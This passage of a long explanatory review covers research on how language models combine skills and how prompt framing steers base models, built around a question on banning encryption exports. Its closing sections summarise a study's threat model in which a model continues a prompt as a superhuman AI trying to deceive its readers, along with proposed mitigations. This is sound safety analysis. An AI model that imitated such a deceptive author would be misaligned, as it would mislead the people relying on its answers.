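There are about 75 million ways to choose five skills out of 100, and pairing each set with one of 1,000 topics gives 75 billion combinations. Yu and colleagues put the size of RedPajama, a public collection of training text, at no more than 50 billion sentences. These counts alone don't show that most combinations are missing from RedPajama, because a single passage that shows ten skills contains 252 different sets of five. We can infer that some of a model's texts are new only if the model succeeds on a larger share of the combinations than its training data could contain.

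Yu and colleagues estimate that share from how common the skills and topics are. If skills occur independently of each other, the expected number of training texts with a given set of k skills and a given topic is

(frequency of a skill)^k × (frequency of a topic) × (number of sentences)

After removing the common skills, Skill-Mix estimates that a skill's average frequency is at most 1.44% and a topic's is at most 0.22%. For five skills, this gives 0.07 training texts per combination, so the training data contain at most 7% of the combinations. GPT-4 earned full marks on 12% of combinations in the stricter version of the test. Even if those included every combination in the training data, the other 5%, about two-fifths of its successes, would be new. For six skills, the training data contain at most 0.1% of the combinations and GPT-4 succeeded on 8%, so nearly all of its successes would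 be new. For four skills, the formula gives about five training texts per combination, so the argument can't show that any of its successes were new.

The argument for five skills is fragile. Yu and colleagues tested only pairs of skills for independence. If sets of five occurred together twice as often as the formula assumes, the limit would rise to 14%, above GPT-4's score. OpenAI also hasn't published GPT-4's training data, and a larger collection would contain more combinations. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) put the limit for five skills at 11% for 2 trillion tokens of text and note that GPT-4 may have trained on more. The argument for six skills is much stronger, because the estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of about 80 for it to fail.

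Both arguments also depend on the grades. If a grader wrongly accepts a sentence as a syllogism, the model gets credit for a combination it didn't produce. On five-skill trials in the original version, Llama 2 70B Chat gave GPT-4 full marks 63% of the time, while GPT-4 gave itself full marks 36% of the time. In a small test, five researchers' grades differed from each other more than their average differed from GPT-4's grades.

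Even a combination that is certainly new may not contain a new idea. A duellist's boast can combine a familiar metaphor with a familiar excuse without either changing the other's meaning. In the question about the encryption ban, by contrast, the result of the legal test depends on the technical fact.

### A theory of why larger models combine more skills

Skill-Mix grew out of a mathematical argument by Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*. They assume that understanding any piece of text requires a handful of skills, drawn at random from a very long list. They also assume that a model's error rate on simple multiple-choice questions about the text closely follows its excess loss, which is the loss minus the unavoidable uncertainty about what people will write next.

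Each text needs a random set of skills, so a small share of misunderstood texts can't include most of the texts for many different skills. A low overall error rate therefore guarantees that the model is competent at most skills. Arora and Goyal extend this to pairs of skills by joining texts at random. If a model misunderstands 10% of single texts, it misunderstands part of at most 20% of texts joined in twos. If a larger model halves the error rate on single texts to 5%, it misunderstands part of at most 10% of the joined texts, which matches the smaller model's error rate on single texts. Each joined text uses two random sets of skills, which can be regrouped into random pairs, so the theory guarantees the larger model the same competence at pairs of skills that it guaranteed the smaller model at single skills.

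Under the scaling laws that Arora and Goyal use, making the model and its training data ten times larger roughly halves the excess loss. Each tenfold increase should therefore at least double the number of skills that a model can combine at the same level of competence. With 10,000 skills, there are about 400 trillion possible sets of four, far more than any training text could contain. A model that is competent at even a tenth of them must be competent at many sets whose skills never appeared together in its training data.

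This theory applies directly to base models because it is about pretraining loss. But in the theory, a combination is missing from the training data only by chance, because the corpus is a finite random sample. Cryptography and trade law, however, seldom appear together because few people write about both. Arora and Goyal say that their measure of competence doesn't cover a change in the kind of text. The measure also assesses understanding rather than writing. A model might follow an argument that joins two fields once someone has written it, but be very unlikely to write such an argument itself.

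### Learning to combine from examples

Zhao and colleagues asked whether small models can learn to combine skills in general, or only the particular combinations they practise. They further trained two post-trained models, Llama 2 13B Chat and Mistral 7B Instruct, on about 14,000 short texts that GPT-4 had written for Skill-Mix. Each text showed one to three skills. Those with two or three drew only on a set of 53 literary and rhetorical skills. The other 48 skills, which included logic, common sense and reasoning about other people's minds, appeared only one at a time.

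The researchers then tested the models on combinations of these 48 skills with new topics. They also trained versions on the single-skill texts alone, to see whether the models had only become better at the individual skills. The shares of trials with full marks were as follows.

| Skills combined | Llama, before | Llama, single-skill texts | Llama, up to three skills | Mistral, before | Mistral, single-skill texts | Mistral, up to three skills |
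|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 43% | 78% | 48% | 64% | 86% |
| 3 | 4% | 5% | 37% | 8% | 20% | 49% |
| 4 | 1% | 1% | 9% | 1% | 5% | 26% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 2% | 1% | 4% | 13% |

Training Llama on single-skill texts raised its score on individual skills from 46% to 87%, but hardly helped it combine three or more. Training on texts with two and three skills did help, although none of these texts combined any of the 48 skills or contained four or five skills. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models learned a general ability to combine skills. This goes further than Arora and Goyal's theory, in which a model can't combine more skills than its training texts do.

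The models also learned faster from texts that combined more skills. Llama combined four skills from the full list in 11% of trials after training on 8,000 texts, about 2,000 of which used three skills, but in 1% after training on about 10,000 texts that used only one or two. If the same holds for pretraining, a modest number of documents that span several fields could help a model combine other fields. But the experiment used post-trained models and one narrow form of writing, and the paper describes the skills as closely related.

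GPT-4 wrote the training texts and graded the results, so it might have favoured models that had learned its style. Claude 3 Opus gave higher scores overall but confirmed the improvement. However, the scores don't establish that these models wrote anything new. With common skills removed, the models trained on up to three skills earned full marks on at most 3% of five-skill combinations, well below the 11% that might already be in the training data. After Zhao and colleagues added about 1,000 texts with four skills, the share with full marks passed 11% for the literary and rhetorical skills but not for the other 48.

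### When examples of the parts make things worse

A prompt can also introduce skills through examples. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that showing a model how to do each part of a task often makes it worse at the whole task, even though the examples should help. They tested 12 open models, including the original Llama models, which are base models, and distilled DeepSeek models, which are post-trained.

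In one task, an asterisk before two words means "replace each word with its opposite", and a hash sign after them means "swap the words". With both signs, "Rich Humble" should become "Proud Poor". The prompt never explains the signs. It contains some examples of opposites, some of swapping and a few of both together, in random order, followed by a new question that needs both.

More examples of the full task raised accuracy, but more examples of its separate parts lowered it. When the number of examples for each part rose from 2 to 30, the average accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter Llama fell by 7.5%. Accuracy fell because the models often matched the question to the examples of a single part and did only that part, for example giving the opposites in their original order. This happened more often when the prompt contained more examples of opposites. The models relied mainly on the signs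 to match questions to examples. When Liu and colleagues gave the full task different signs from its parts, extra examples of the parts had little effect.

Writing out the intermediate result in the examples of the full task didn't reliably help. Given "Grow Respect", a model correctly wrote "Shrink Disrespect" as its first step. It should then only have swapped the words, but it also took the opposites again and ended with "Respect Grow". The model carried out two steps but failed to match the examples to the right step.

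Liu and colleagues therefore labelled the steps in every example and put question marks in place of missing steps. An example of opposites showed steps one and two, with question marks for step three, while an example of swapping began with question marks. With 30 examples of each part and two of the full task, average accuracy over nine tasks changed as follows for four of the models.

| Model | Answers only | With written steps | With labelled steps and gaps |
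|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 65B | 63.4% | 64.0% | 75.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 80.8% | 77.6% | 87.2% |
| Mistral 8x7B | 71.2% | 77.6% | 87.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.2% | 92.2% | 91.3% |

The labelled format was best for 10 of the 12 models. The examples of the parts contained the same useful information even without labels, and many of the models could use it once the labels showed where it belonged. But the labels supply part of the answer, because whoever writes them has already worked out how the task divides into steps.

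The tasks use arbitrary signs, so the results may not carry over fully to ordinary questions. But they suggest that if someone fills a prompt with examples of pure legal analysis and pure cryptography and then asks about the encryption ban, a model may answer the question as if it were just another legal problem.

### Skills that work alone but fail together

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a model had to work out from examples which skills a question needed. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) removes that difficulty by telling the model which skills to use and in what order. Each skill is a *soft prompt*, a block of 20 input vectors found by training while the model's weights stay fixed. Placing the block before an input makes the model carry out one operation. One block moves the first digit of a number to the end, which turns 26647378 into 66473782. Another swaps neighbouring digits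 in pairs, which turns that result into 66747328.

The study used four base models with extra pretraining on digit operations, and three post-trained models that edited names and totals in short records. The researchers trained each block without the other new blocks. They then compared placing two blocks before the same input with running the model twice, the second time on the output of the first run.

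| Task | Both skills in one call | One skill per call |
|---|---|---|
| Digit operations, four models | 0.9% to 6.4% | 88.2% to 100% |
| Record edits, three models | 1.1% to 7.6% | 99.0% to 100% |

The 88.2% includes a training run in which one skill failed, and without that run it is 98.1%. The models could thus perform both operations almost perfectly, but hardly ever one after the other in a single call. Two calls also give a model more computation and a written intermediate result, so the comparison doesn't show which of these it lacked. (Dividing a task over several calls is a prompting method in its own right, which a later section covers.)

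One control shows that the digit skills can work with other operations in a single call. The researchers had trained each skill in combination with operations that the model already knew from pretraining, such as reversing the digits. With these operations, median accuracy was 100% in either order on all four models, though one model fell below 90% in 26 of 108 cases when the operation from pretraining came first. The control does not show whether the combinations worked because the skill was trained with these operations or because the model had learned the operations in pretraining.

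Another experiment suggests that training a block alongside others matters, and that the effect can be very specific to those blocks. The researchers retrained skills on two of the models alongside other learned blocks, and median accuracy on the combinations rose to 98.0% and 95.3%. When they replaced those other blocks with new ones that performed the same operations and scored at least 90% alone, median accuracy fell to 12.7% and 0.5%. The training had apparently fitted the skills to particular sets of vectors rather than to operations such as swapping.

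Soft prompts are unusually fragile, so these results are limited evidence about skills learned in pretraining. Leaving a gap of 20 empty positions between a digit skill and its input suppressed the skill in 63 of 66 cases. Inserting random or neutral material during training made skills much more robust. On the smallest model, every skill then survived such insertions, but a second trained skill still suppressed the first in 73 of 81 cases. Something other than distance must therefore have interfered, though the researchers could not identify a common mechanism.

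Written instructions worked better for some combinations. For the record edits, the researchers replaced each block with a short document that described the procedure and gave two worked examples. On the largest model (7 billion parameters), one call with documents came within ten points of two calls on 17 of 29 pairs. These included 16 of the 18 pairs whose edits concern different fields, such as abbreviating a first name and doubling the total, although soft prompts had failed on all 18.

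Prompting with documents failed on the six pairs in which both edits change the total and their order matters, such as adding 5 and then doubling. On the two smaller models, it still failed on most of the pairs that could be tested. Documents also contain information that soft prompts don't, so the improvement may come from the worked examples rather than from ordinary words.

### A fact in one language, a question in another

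Base models are surprisingly bad at stating a fact in one language when they learned it in another. People who speak both Arabic and English can usually learn a fact from an Arabic book and state it in English. A language model that has learned both languages would be expected to do the same, even if no English text contains the fact.

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, pretrained models from scratch on equal amounts of English and Arabic. Into the training text they mixed 2,048 invented facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. Each fact appeared about 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language, in varied wordings. The researchers then fitted a line to the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions:

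accuracy in English = constant + a × (English appearances) + b × (Arabic appearances)

The ratio b/a measures the effect of one Arabic appearance relative to one English appearance. The average of this ratio and the same ratio in the other direction was 0.9% for a model with 360 million parameters, so a fact needed about 110 appearances in one language to have the effect of a single appearance in the other. With 7 billion parameters, the average was 5.9%, or about 17 appearances. These are base models, so post-training can't have caused the problem.

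English and Arabic differ in grammar, script and much else. To find out which difference matters, Gaber and colleagues trained models on two copies of English that were identical except that every token had a different number in each. The models therefore had no direct sign that a word in one copy was the same word in the other. Almost nothing carried over between the copies. The transfer score was −2.6%, which the researchers attribute to noise around zero, and a larger model did no better. The models had learned similar structures for the two copies but had not connected the matching words.

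Partly sharing representations helped only above a certain level of sharing. The score was 8.6% when matching tokens shared 20% of the numbers that represent them in the network, and 82.7% when they shared 50%. When Gaber and colleagues gave matching tokens identical representations at the start but let them change freely during training, the score reached 78.6%, so training undid some of the sharing.

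With real languages, replacing each Arabic word with an English one from a dictionary before the model read it raised the score from 0.9% to 12.6%. Mixing words of both languages in the same document, a common remedy, achieved only 2.2%. Different tokens are enough to keep knowledge in two languages separate, but 12.6% is still low, so they are probably not the only obstacle to sharing knowledge between English and Arabic. An imperfect dictionary and differences in grammar may explain some of the remaining gap.

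Studies of real facts find more transfer, but still not much. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) removed every Persian mention of certain people and things from a model's further pretraining. The model still answered Persian questions about facts from English text correctly 39.9% of the time, against a floor of 26.0%. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that transfer develops early in training and covers more kinds of facts between languages that share a script and many words. That fits the experiment with two copies of English, although such languages are often similar in other ways too.

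Lawyers and cryptographers who write in English share most of their tokens, so this barrier should be much lower between their fields. But if the relevant ruling exists only in Arabic, a prompter who asks in English might conclude that the model hasn't learned the ruling, when it could have answered the same question in Arabic.

### Which combinations work

Combinations work best when the prompt names each part and no part depends on another's result. Examples include GPT-4's texts for Skill-Mix and edits to different fields of a record. Zhao and colleagues found that training on other combinations also helps, even if the particular skills have never appeared together.

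Models often fail when one step needs the result of another and they can't write that result down. This happens with both skills and two-hop questions, and even written instructions did not fix it for edits to the same total. Separately learned skills can also fail to combine when no step depends on another, as the soft prompts did on edits to different fields. A model also can't combine knowledge that it fails to recall from the question, which often happens across languages.

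The legal step in the question about the encryption ban likewise has to come after the technical one. But in nearly all of these experiments, someone had already chosen the skills or shown examples of how to combine them, so we can learn little from them about whether a model would recognise on its own that it needs a second field.

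## How can a prompt make the rare output the likely continuation?

One way to get a rare combination out of a base model is *framing*, or making the context look like a kind of document that would likely continue with the wanted output. Framing works through author inference, by giving more weight to authors who would produce that output in their ordinary work. In tests of general knowledge, a label naming a good source has raised a base model's scores by several points, while praise for the supposed author has had small and mixed effects. A frame that no real author would plausibly write can make the output worse.

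### Choosing a document and narrowing it down

The prompter first chooses a real document in which the wanted output would be ordinary, and writes its opening up to the point where the output would begin. The prompter then looks for other plausible continuations and rewrites the opening until they no longer fit.

Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, recommend prompts that are inconsistent with unwanted continuations as well as consistent with the wanted one. If a prompt is "Translate French to English:" followed by a French sentence, GPT-3 often adds another French sentence, because a passage for translation can be longer than one sentence. Adding a line break after the sentence helps, as does putting the sentence in quotation marks, though a French passage may itself contain quotations. The most reliable version puts "French:" before the sentence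 and "English:" on the line below it, where little except a translation would make sense.

They compared such formats on two of the original GPT-3 models. The scores below use BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely the wording of a translation matches a human translation. None of the prompts includes an example.

| Prompt | Babbage (smaller) | Curie (larger) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format, as reproduced by Reynolds and McDonell | 15.9 | 18.7 |
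| "French:" and "English:" labels | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| A "masterful French translator" who "flawlessly translates" the phrase | 26.5 | 32.9 |

When the models failed under OpenAI's format, they often wrote more French, or a row of underscores as if for a student to fill in, instead of attempting a translation. The other two formats should make these continuations less likely, though Reynolds and McDonell did not count how often they still occurred. Praising the translator added three points on the smaller model but nothing on the larger one, so most of the improvement seems to come from making clear what kind of text comes next. The test covers only one task, and translation from French is not a rare skill.

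A direct prompt names the task or shows where its result belongs, while a proxy prompt names a person or situation that people associate with the wanted behaviour. Suppose a user wants GPT-3 to explain a subject thoroughly and simply, and to point out the user's mistakes. Reynolds and McDonell warn that a prompt listing these wishes may produce a comic dialogue in which the other speaker always tells the user he is wrong. A dialogue between a teacher and a student implies the same qualities, and the model is more likely to keep to it because the form is so familiar.

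A proxy can thus convey a combination of qualities that would be hard to list, but it also brings associations the prompter may not want. For example, a report commissioned by the government that imposed an export ban will probably defend the ban. In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave three small post-trained models the same texts with differently slanted instructions, such as to look for support or for contradictions. The wording changed the models' judgements and which evidence they used. A frame can therefore make an answer more one-sided without making it more or less accurate on average.

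### Three prompts for one question

The following prompts for the question about the encryption ban are illustrations. The predictions about them come from the theory of author inference and not from a trial. The simplest prompt is a bare question:

> Can a government lawfully ban the export of a new encryption algorithm?

A student, a journalist or a forum user could have written this, and very few of them know both trade law and cryptography. The model might continue with more questions, a short reply from another user or a general article on export controls. An answer that combines the two fields is therefore unlikely.

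A second prompt names an expert:

> We asked Dr Ruth Ostrow, the world's leading authority on both cryptography and trade law, whether a government can lawfully ban the export of a new encryption algorithm. "The answer," she told us, "

Dr Ostrow is invented, and the text looks like the start of a magazine interview or a scene in a novel. A novelist has to write a brilliant lawyer's lines, but usually knows much less law than the character is supposed to know. A journalist would quote a real expert but shorten her reasoning for general readers. This prompt should make the answer more likely to mention both fields, but it may do less to make the answer apply one to the other. Naming a real trade lawyer would give better evidence of legal knowledge, but would make a step that depends on cryptography less likely.

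Reynolds and McDonell tried a more elaborate version, a story about a machine that finds the person best qualified to answer a question. For a question about how to keep advanced AI in line with human interests, GPT-3 named Elon Musk, and the narrator remarked that he had expected a philosopher or a computer scientist. When one of the two gave the machine a school algebra problem, it produced the mathematician John von Neumann, who stared at the narrator in silence. Both continuations work well as fiction, which doesn't require a correct answer.

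A third prompt is the opening of a document that two specialists wrote together:

> **Joint opinion on the export ban**
>
> The Trade Committee asked a cryptographer and a specialist in trade law whether the ban on exporting a new encryption algorithm is lawful. Each author has checked the other's reasoning, and both accept responsibility for all of it.
>
> *Reasons*
>
> 1\.

People who write such opinions have to answer the question they were given, and their readers will act on the answer. The sentence about shared responsibility makes it less likely that each author will write a separate essay. The heading and the number rule out a table of contents or a page of acknowledgements. The reasons come before the verdict because, as Reynolds and McDonell point out, a model that gives its verdict first may use the rest of the text to justify it. This opening should give much more weight to authors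 who know both fields than the other two openings do.

The prompt already links cryptography to a legal question, so the result can't show that the model would have made that link unprompted. The model still has to find which technical fact matters and why. A heading such as "Why substitutes available abroad defeat the security defence" would probably work better, but only because the prompter had already worked out how the two fields connect.

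### How strong a cue has to be

Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much evidence a prompt has to provide. Let a joint author be one who knows both fields. Then

odds of a joint author after the opening = odds before × p(opening | joint author) / p(opening | other author)

To raise the share of joint authors from 1% to 60%, as in the earlier example of author inference, the opening must be about 150 times as common among joint authors as among everyone else, because the odds have to rise from 1:99 to 3:2. A boast of expertise that joint authors make ten times as often as others would raise their share to only 9%. Two independent details, each twelve times as common among joint authors, would raise it to 59%.

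Adjectives make weak cues because anyone can write "leading authority". A reference to the right technical standard in the right place would be a much stronger cue, because few people outside the field could supply it. But the strongest cues also tend to contain part of the answer.

The calculation assumes that the model weighs evidence as an ideal predictor would. It also leaves out how well the model can predict what a joint author would write. If the model predicts this poorly, even a perfect frame won't help much.

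### Asking for an opinion or for an observation

A prompter can also choose between a document that states what people think and one that records what they saw. Cunningham's example about Venus, described earlier, depends on this choice. Asking the question directly invites the model to predict a human opinion. If the prompt instead begins an astronomer's record of an observation, the model is predicting something about the world, because what the astronomer writes depends on where the planet is.

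In another of Cunningham's hypotheticals, the same contrast could help people discover a pattern that no scientist has noticed. If someone asks a model whether the records contain an unknown pattern, it should answer as a scientist of the time would, that none is known. But the model could continue the records for hundreds of dates, and if its predictions followed the pattern, people could find it by studying those predictions.

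The closest thing to a measurement of whether an export ban is lawful is probably a tribunal's judgment, which records a decision rather than a commentator's guess at one. Judges also routinely apply legal tests to facts that technical witnesses have explained. For a base model, the opening of a judgment might therefore be an even better frame than a joint opinion.

A line in an observer's log always contains a result, so a model prompted to continue the log will write one even when it has no basis for predicting it. An honest expert might instead say that nobody knows. Prompts framed as records are therefore safest when someone can check the prediction.

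### Labels from outside the text

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, distinguish between a text that mentions the New York Times and an article that a model has observed at the newspaper's web address. Anyone, including a parodist, can type the newspaper's name, but few people can publish on its site. The address is metadata, or information about a document from outside its text. Metadata can be wrong, but it should be better evidence of who wrote a document than a claim in its text.

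Most base models can't make full use of this, because pretraining usually presents documents without their addresses. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the source site's domain name in front of each document for the first 90% of pretraining. They left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. The model learned to predict only the documents, not the domain names. Their main experiments trained a base model with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens of web text.

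The researchers could then put a web address in front of a question. They compared the addresses of Fact Monster, a trivia website, and 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. The table gives accuracy in per cent when the prompt contained no worked examples.

| Address before the question | Easier school science | Harder school science | Common sense | Elementary science facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
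| None | 69.6 | 43.2 | 54.7 | 48.4 |
| 4chan | 66.7 | 41.1 | 53.6 | 47.8 |
| Fact Monster | 70.7 | 45.7 | 60.9 | 52.4 |

Changing the address at the start of the prompt, which was only a few tokens long, changed accuracy on common-sense questions by 7.3 points. The weights were the same and the address contained none of the answers, so the model must have contained knowledge that the worse address did not elicit. This is very clear evidence that conditioning can elicit knowledge, though it concerns common knowledge and a small model.

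The address does not even have to exist. Gao and colleagues made up one for each of ten tests, such as the address of an imaginary fact-quiz site, and did not try out alternatives. The average score of the model trained with addresses rose from 56.7 to 57.2, while that of an ordinary model hardly moved, from 55.7 to 55.8. The prompts in this comparison contained five worked examples, which had already shown the model what kind of answer to give, so the address may have had less to add. Chance could also explain some of such a small gain, because each test used 1,000 questions and the researchers trained each model only once. (The paper's introduction credits an invented address with a gain of six points on common-sense questions, but its detailed results show that gain for Fact Monster.)

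When the researchers replaced every address with a random string, the model's average score without a label was the same as with real addresses. The benefit to training therefore seems to come from identifying which documents belong together, regardless of the labels' wording. A prompter, however, needs meaningful labels. The model can interpret the address of an imaginary quiz site only because it has learned how the words in an address relate to the site's contents.

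In an ordinary base model, web addresses barely affected accuracy, although a Wikipedia address did make the text less offensive. Ordinary models apparently infer something about tone from an address, but a document's style and layout probably give them stronger evidence. Developers could make their models much easier to steer with addresses and similar cues by including reliable metadata in pretraining.

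A player's rating would be a similar label for chess. Game records often list both players' ratings above the moves, so a model trained on complete records could learn to play better after higher ratings. Karvonen's chess networks had to infer skill from the moves alone. Maia-2 receives the rating as a separate input, and it played better at higher ratings in the experiment described earlier. But Jiao and colleagues chose positions where this happened, so the experiment doesn't show how much a rating helps in general. A separate input is also harder for a network to ignore than a line of text.

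### Do expert personas help?

Telling a model that it is an expert can make its answers less accurate, although many guides to prompting recommend starting with a sentence such as "You are an expert in trade law". *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) tests expert personas on models that appear to be post-trained. The personas lowered accuracy in all four groups of subjects on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and the shortest persona lowered it least.

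On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended tasks scored out of ten, long personas raised scores in five of eight categories, including extracting information from a text (by 0.65 points) and science and engineering (by 0.60). They lowered scores for coding by 0.65, for the humanities by 0.20 and for mathematics by 0.10. The paper suggests that a persona may push a model towards following instructions and away from recalling facts. The size and direction of the effect also depended on the model and on where the persona appeared in the prompt.

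A description of the person asking can also affect a model's accuracy. *Who's Asking?* (2025) added such descriptions to factual questions for six post-trained models. Descriptions unrelated to the question usually lowered accuracy. On a test about biomedical research, they reduced a model's accuracy by up to 55% relative to its accuracy without them. Descriptions of someone who works in the relevant field raised accuracy on that test for almost all of the models.

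These findings don't carry over directly to base models. A post-trained model has already learned to answer as a competent assistant, so an expert persona brings out less hidden ability. A base model has no default character, so its output depends more on its estimate of the author. Framing may therefore help a base model more, as the results with web addresses suggest.

The usual persona sentence will probably also work badly with a base model. "You are an expert in trade law" rarely appears outside prompts, training exercises and games, so a base model might continue it with more instructions, or with a character's idea of how an expert talks. The sentence can also make the text less like the documents in which the model learned the fact. Multiple-choice questions, for example, normally appear in exams and study guides, which rarely call the reader an expert. Shaib and colleagues found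 that an unfamiliar grammatical pattern alone can stop a model from producing a fact it has learned, and an unfamiliar kind of document may have a similar effect.

The most direct evidence about base models is still the "masterful French translator" prompt, which helped one GPT-3 model and not the other. Overall, the evidence suggests showing expertise through the kind of document and leaving out the praise, since a real joint opinion doesn't include claims that its authors are brilliant.

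### When the frame looks false

A base model continues a text as though something explains it, and the most likely explanation for a strange text may be that it is fiction, a joke or a mistake. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' GPT Wrangling* describes an example from Janus, a pseudonymous AI researcher who experimented extensively with GPT-3. Sometimes, in a story set in the Victorian era, GPT-3 had a character take out her mobile phone. The most natural reason for a person to write such a scene is that the setting isn't really Victorian England, so the characters began to discuss the inconsistencies in their world and wonder whether they were in a dream or a simulation.

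The same thing can happen when a prompter asks for too much. Suppose that one in 1,000 documents on a subject is a parody, and that a very grand title is 1,000 times as common among parodies as among serious documents. About half of the documents with that title are then parodies, so an ideal predictor would continue the title as a parody about half the time. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)", which could be the title of a serious book on *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, or of an April Fools' post.

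A model may also extend the prompt instead of answering it. Web pages contain many prompts, and an unlikely text that demands a brilliant answer looks more like a prompt than like anything else. This risk has presumably grown since 2023, as people have published far more prompts.

More evidence in the prompt can make it more likely that a suspicious title is serious. Hubinger and colleagues suggest adding technical reviews of the textbook, news reports from reliable outlets and proof that the post was still online on other days. Each addition has to be plausible itself, though, and a long list of endorsements could look like part of the joke.

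Even a frame that succeeds may only produce a text that *claims* to contain what the prompter wants. Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, a post-trained model, the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". It began by explaining that there was no single solution. When they added the words "ARC Technical Report", after a research group that works on the problem, the model wrote an introduction that promised a full solution. They note that nobody could tell from this whether it was the model's best attempt. (The untuned GPT-3 model repeated itself too much for a clear comparison, but it also seemed to treat the plain title as unlikely to deliver a solution.)

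An early user tried a more detailed version, probably on a post-trained model. The user wrote that most experts had thought the problem insoluble until a paper by Smith and Jones convinced nearly all of them otherwise, and left the model to describe the paper. The model proposed building a second AI to supervise the morals of the first, but didn't explain how to make the second one trustworthy. If a prompt says that a paper convinced nearly everyone, the likely continuation is a persuasive idea, and when the model doesn't know the solution, a persuasive mistake fits the prompt just as well as a correct answer.

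The joint opinion on the encryption ban is less prone to these problems because real committees commission such documents. But a version in which the world's ten greatest lawyers and cryptographers solve the problem in one paragraph would probably produce a weaker answer than the plain version would.

### Worlds that differ from ours and dates in the future

Hubinger and colleagues treat a language model as a predictor of what its data collection would have recorded. They compare data collection to a camera, because the model's only access to the world is through the text that people put online and developers gather. A prompt is evidence that a certain text has appeared in front of the camera, and the model infers what the world must be like for that to happen. So a prompter can't stipulate a fact. Someone who writes that a proof is correct has only given the model evidence that a text makes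 this claim.

In principle, this lets a prompter ask for work that nobody has done. The prompt might describe a researcher starting a project, then begin the report she publishes a year later. To continue the report well, the model would have to predict a year of research. A *counterfactual* frame places the report in a version of the present where, for instance, far more people have worked on the subject. A future-dated frame has the model predict what people will have written by 2050, when they may know much more.

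Adding a future date to a prompt is easy but may have little effect. A model trained only on past text might treat a page dated 2050 as most likely a present-day page about the future. Hubinger and colleagues tested this informally on post-trained GPT-3.5 models. One model tended to use "today" for the actual present when it wrote a text with a future date. Another often classified newspaper articles as inauthentic when they were dated after 2022, though it had accepted the same articles with earlier dates.

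The second result was erratic. The model sometimes rejected an article dated 2050 but accepted the same article dated 2100. It also accepted a report of snow in New York in July, so it was not checking dates carefully. The researchers had included an example in which a future date seemed to improve the output, but they removed it after further tests left them unsure that the effect was real.

Training could make dates more useful. Developers could present documents in chronological order, so that the model always predicts later text from earlier text. They could also attach a reliable date to every document, as Gao and colleagues did with addresses. A prompter could then set the date directly instead of mentioning it in the text. It is still uncertain whether a model that has learned to predict the next month could predict the next 25 years.

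If the model only predicts text from versions of the present, a frame can draw out only what people could plausibly write today. A model might have the knowledge to produce a better answer than any living person could, but asking for a human document would not elicit it. Hubinger and colleagues think that careful conditioning might reach up to what any conceivable person or group of people could do, which is much more than a typical author does. An answer that joins cryptography and trade law is well within that range, since two specialists could write it together.

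### When the likeliest author is another AI

Beyond that range, the most plausible author of a text may no longer be human. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an exceptionally strong chess game. In 1990, the predicted players would have been two great humans, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a computer. As AI systems improve, the same will happen to other kinds of work, and prompting for superhuman quality will increasingly mean prompting the model to imitate an AI.

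Language models sometimes attribute text to AI systems. Astral Codex Ten describes how GPT-3 could get stuck in a loop and then present the result as an example of a language model's output. GPT-3's training data included discussions of GPT-2, an earlier model known for such loops. GPT-3.5 once ended an essay on the future of AI by attributing it to "an AI writer". When Hubinger and colleagues asked for the author at the start of the essay instead, the model gave a human name. They caution that this model's post-training may have taught it to describe itself as an AI.

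Their main concern is that a model might predict the writing of a superhuman AI that is trying to deceive its readers. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to such an AI existing, and the AI would certainly produce the text the prompt describes, while people have only a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing it. The deceptive AI is then ten times as likely to be the author, and it accounts for about 91% of the probability. A more demanding prompt lowers the chance that people would produce the text, but not the chance that the AI would.

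The model only needs to represent the possibility of such an AI, so it doesn't need to have seen one. It also doesn't have to be superhuman itself. It would imitate a brilliant manipulator imperfectly, but people would be unwise to follow the advice of anyone trying hard to imitate one. This argument assumes that a model forms a coherent picture of the world and draws the right conclusions from improbable evidence. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that real models may work differently, and their samples from GPT-3.5 are too few to settle the matter.

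They discuss several ways to keep the predicted author human, each with a weakness.

- A prompt can describe a world in which nobody could have built advanced AI, for example after a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips. But the model may still suspect that a hidden AI already exists, and an elaborate disaster may look like fiction.
- Developers can train on text from before AI systems wrote much of it, at the cost of losing recent knowledge.
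- Developers can filter AI-written text out of newer data. Some would probably get through, and an AI could also influence what people write.
- A prompter can divide the work into parts that people could plausibly do, and ask for each part in a separate prompt. If the model's output from one prompt goes into the next, however, the improbability builds up, because a year of research that appears overnight is less believable than one that takes a year.

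A milder version of the problem seems more relevant to rare combinations of ordinary human knowledge. Many recent base models were trained on a lot of text by other models, which often covers several fields in the same smooth style. A prompt that begins a polished report on cryptography and trade law could therefore suggest an AI assistant as a likely author, and the continuation might then have an assistant's habits and mistakes. A prompter could try to avoid this by giving the document a specific setting and a date before such assistants existed, though that would also make newer facts less likely to appear.

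Hubinger and colleagues recommend asking for no more than a model can do, since a frame that asks for more adds risk without improving the answer. They suggest writing a series of increasingly improbable frames, measuring the model's performance with each, and stopping when the results no longer improve. For the encryption ban, the series might run from the bare question to a law student's essay, a barrister's advice and the joint opinion. If the joint opinion does no better than the barrister's advice, there is no reason to try a frame claiming that every expert in the world has endorsed it.

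## What do examples, written steps and several simulated experts add?

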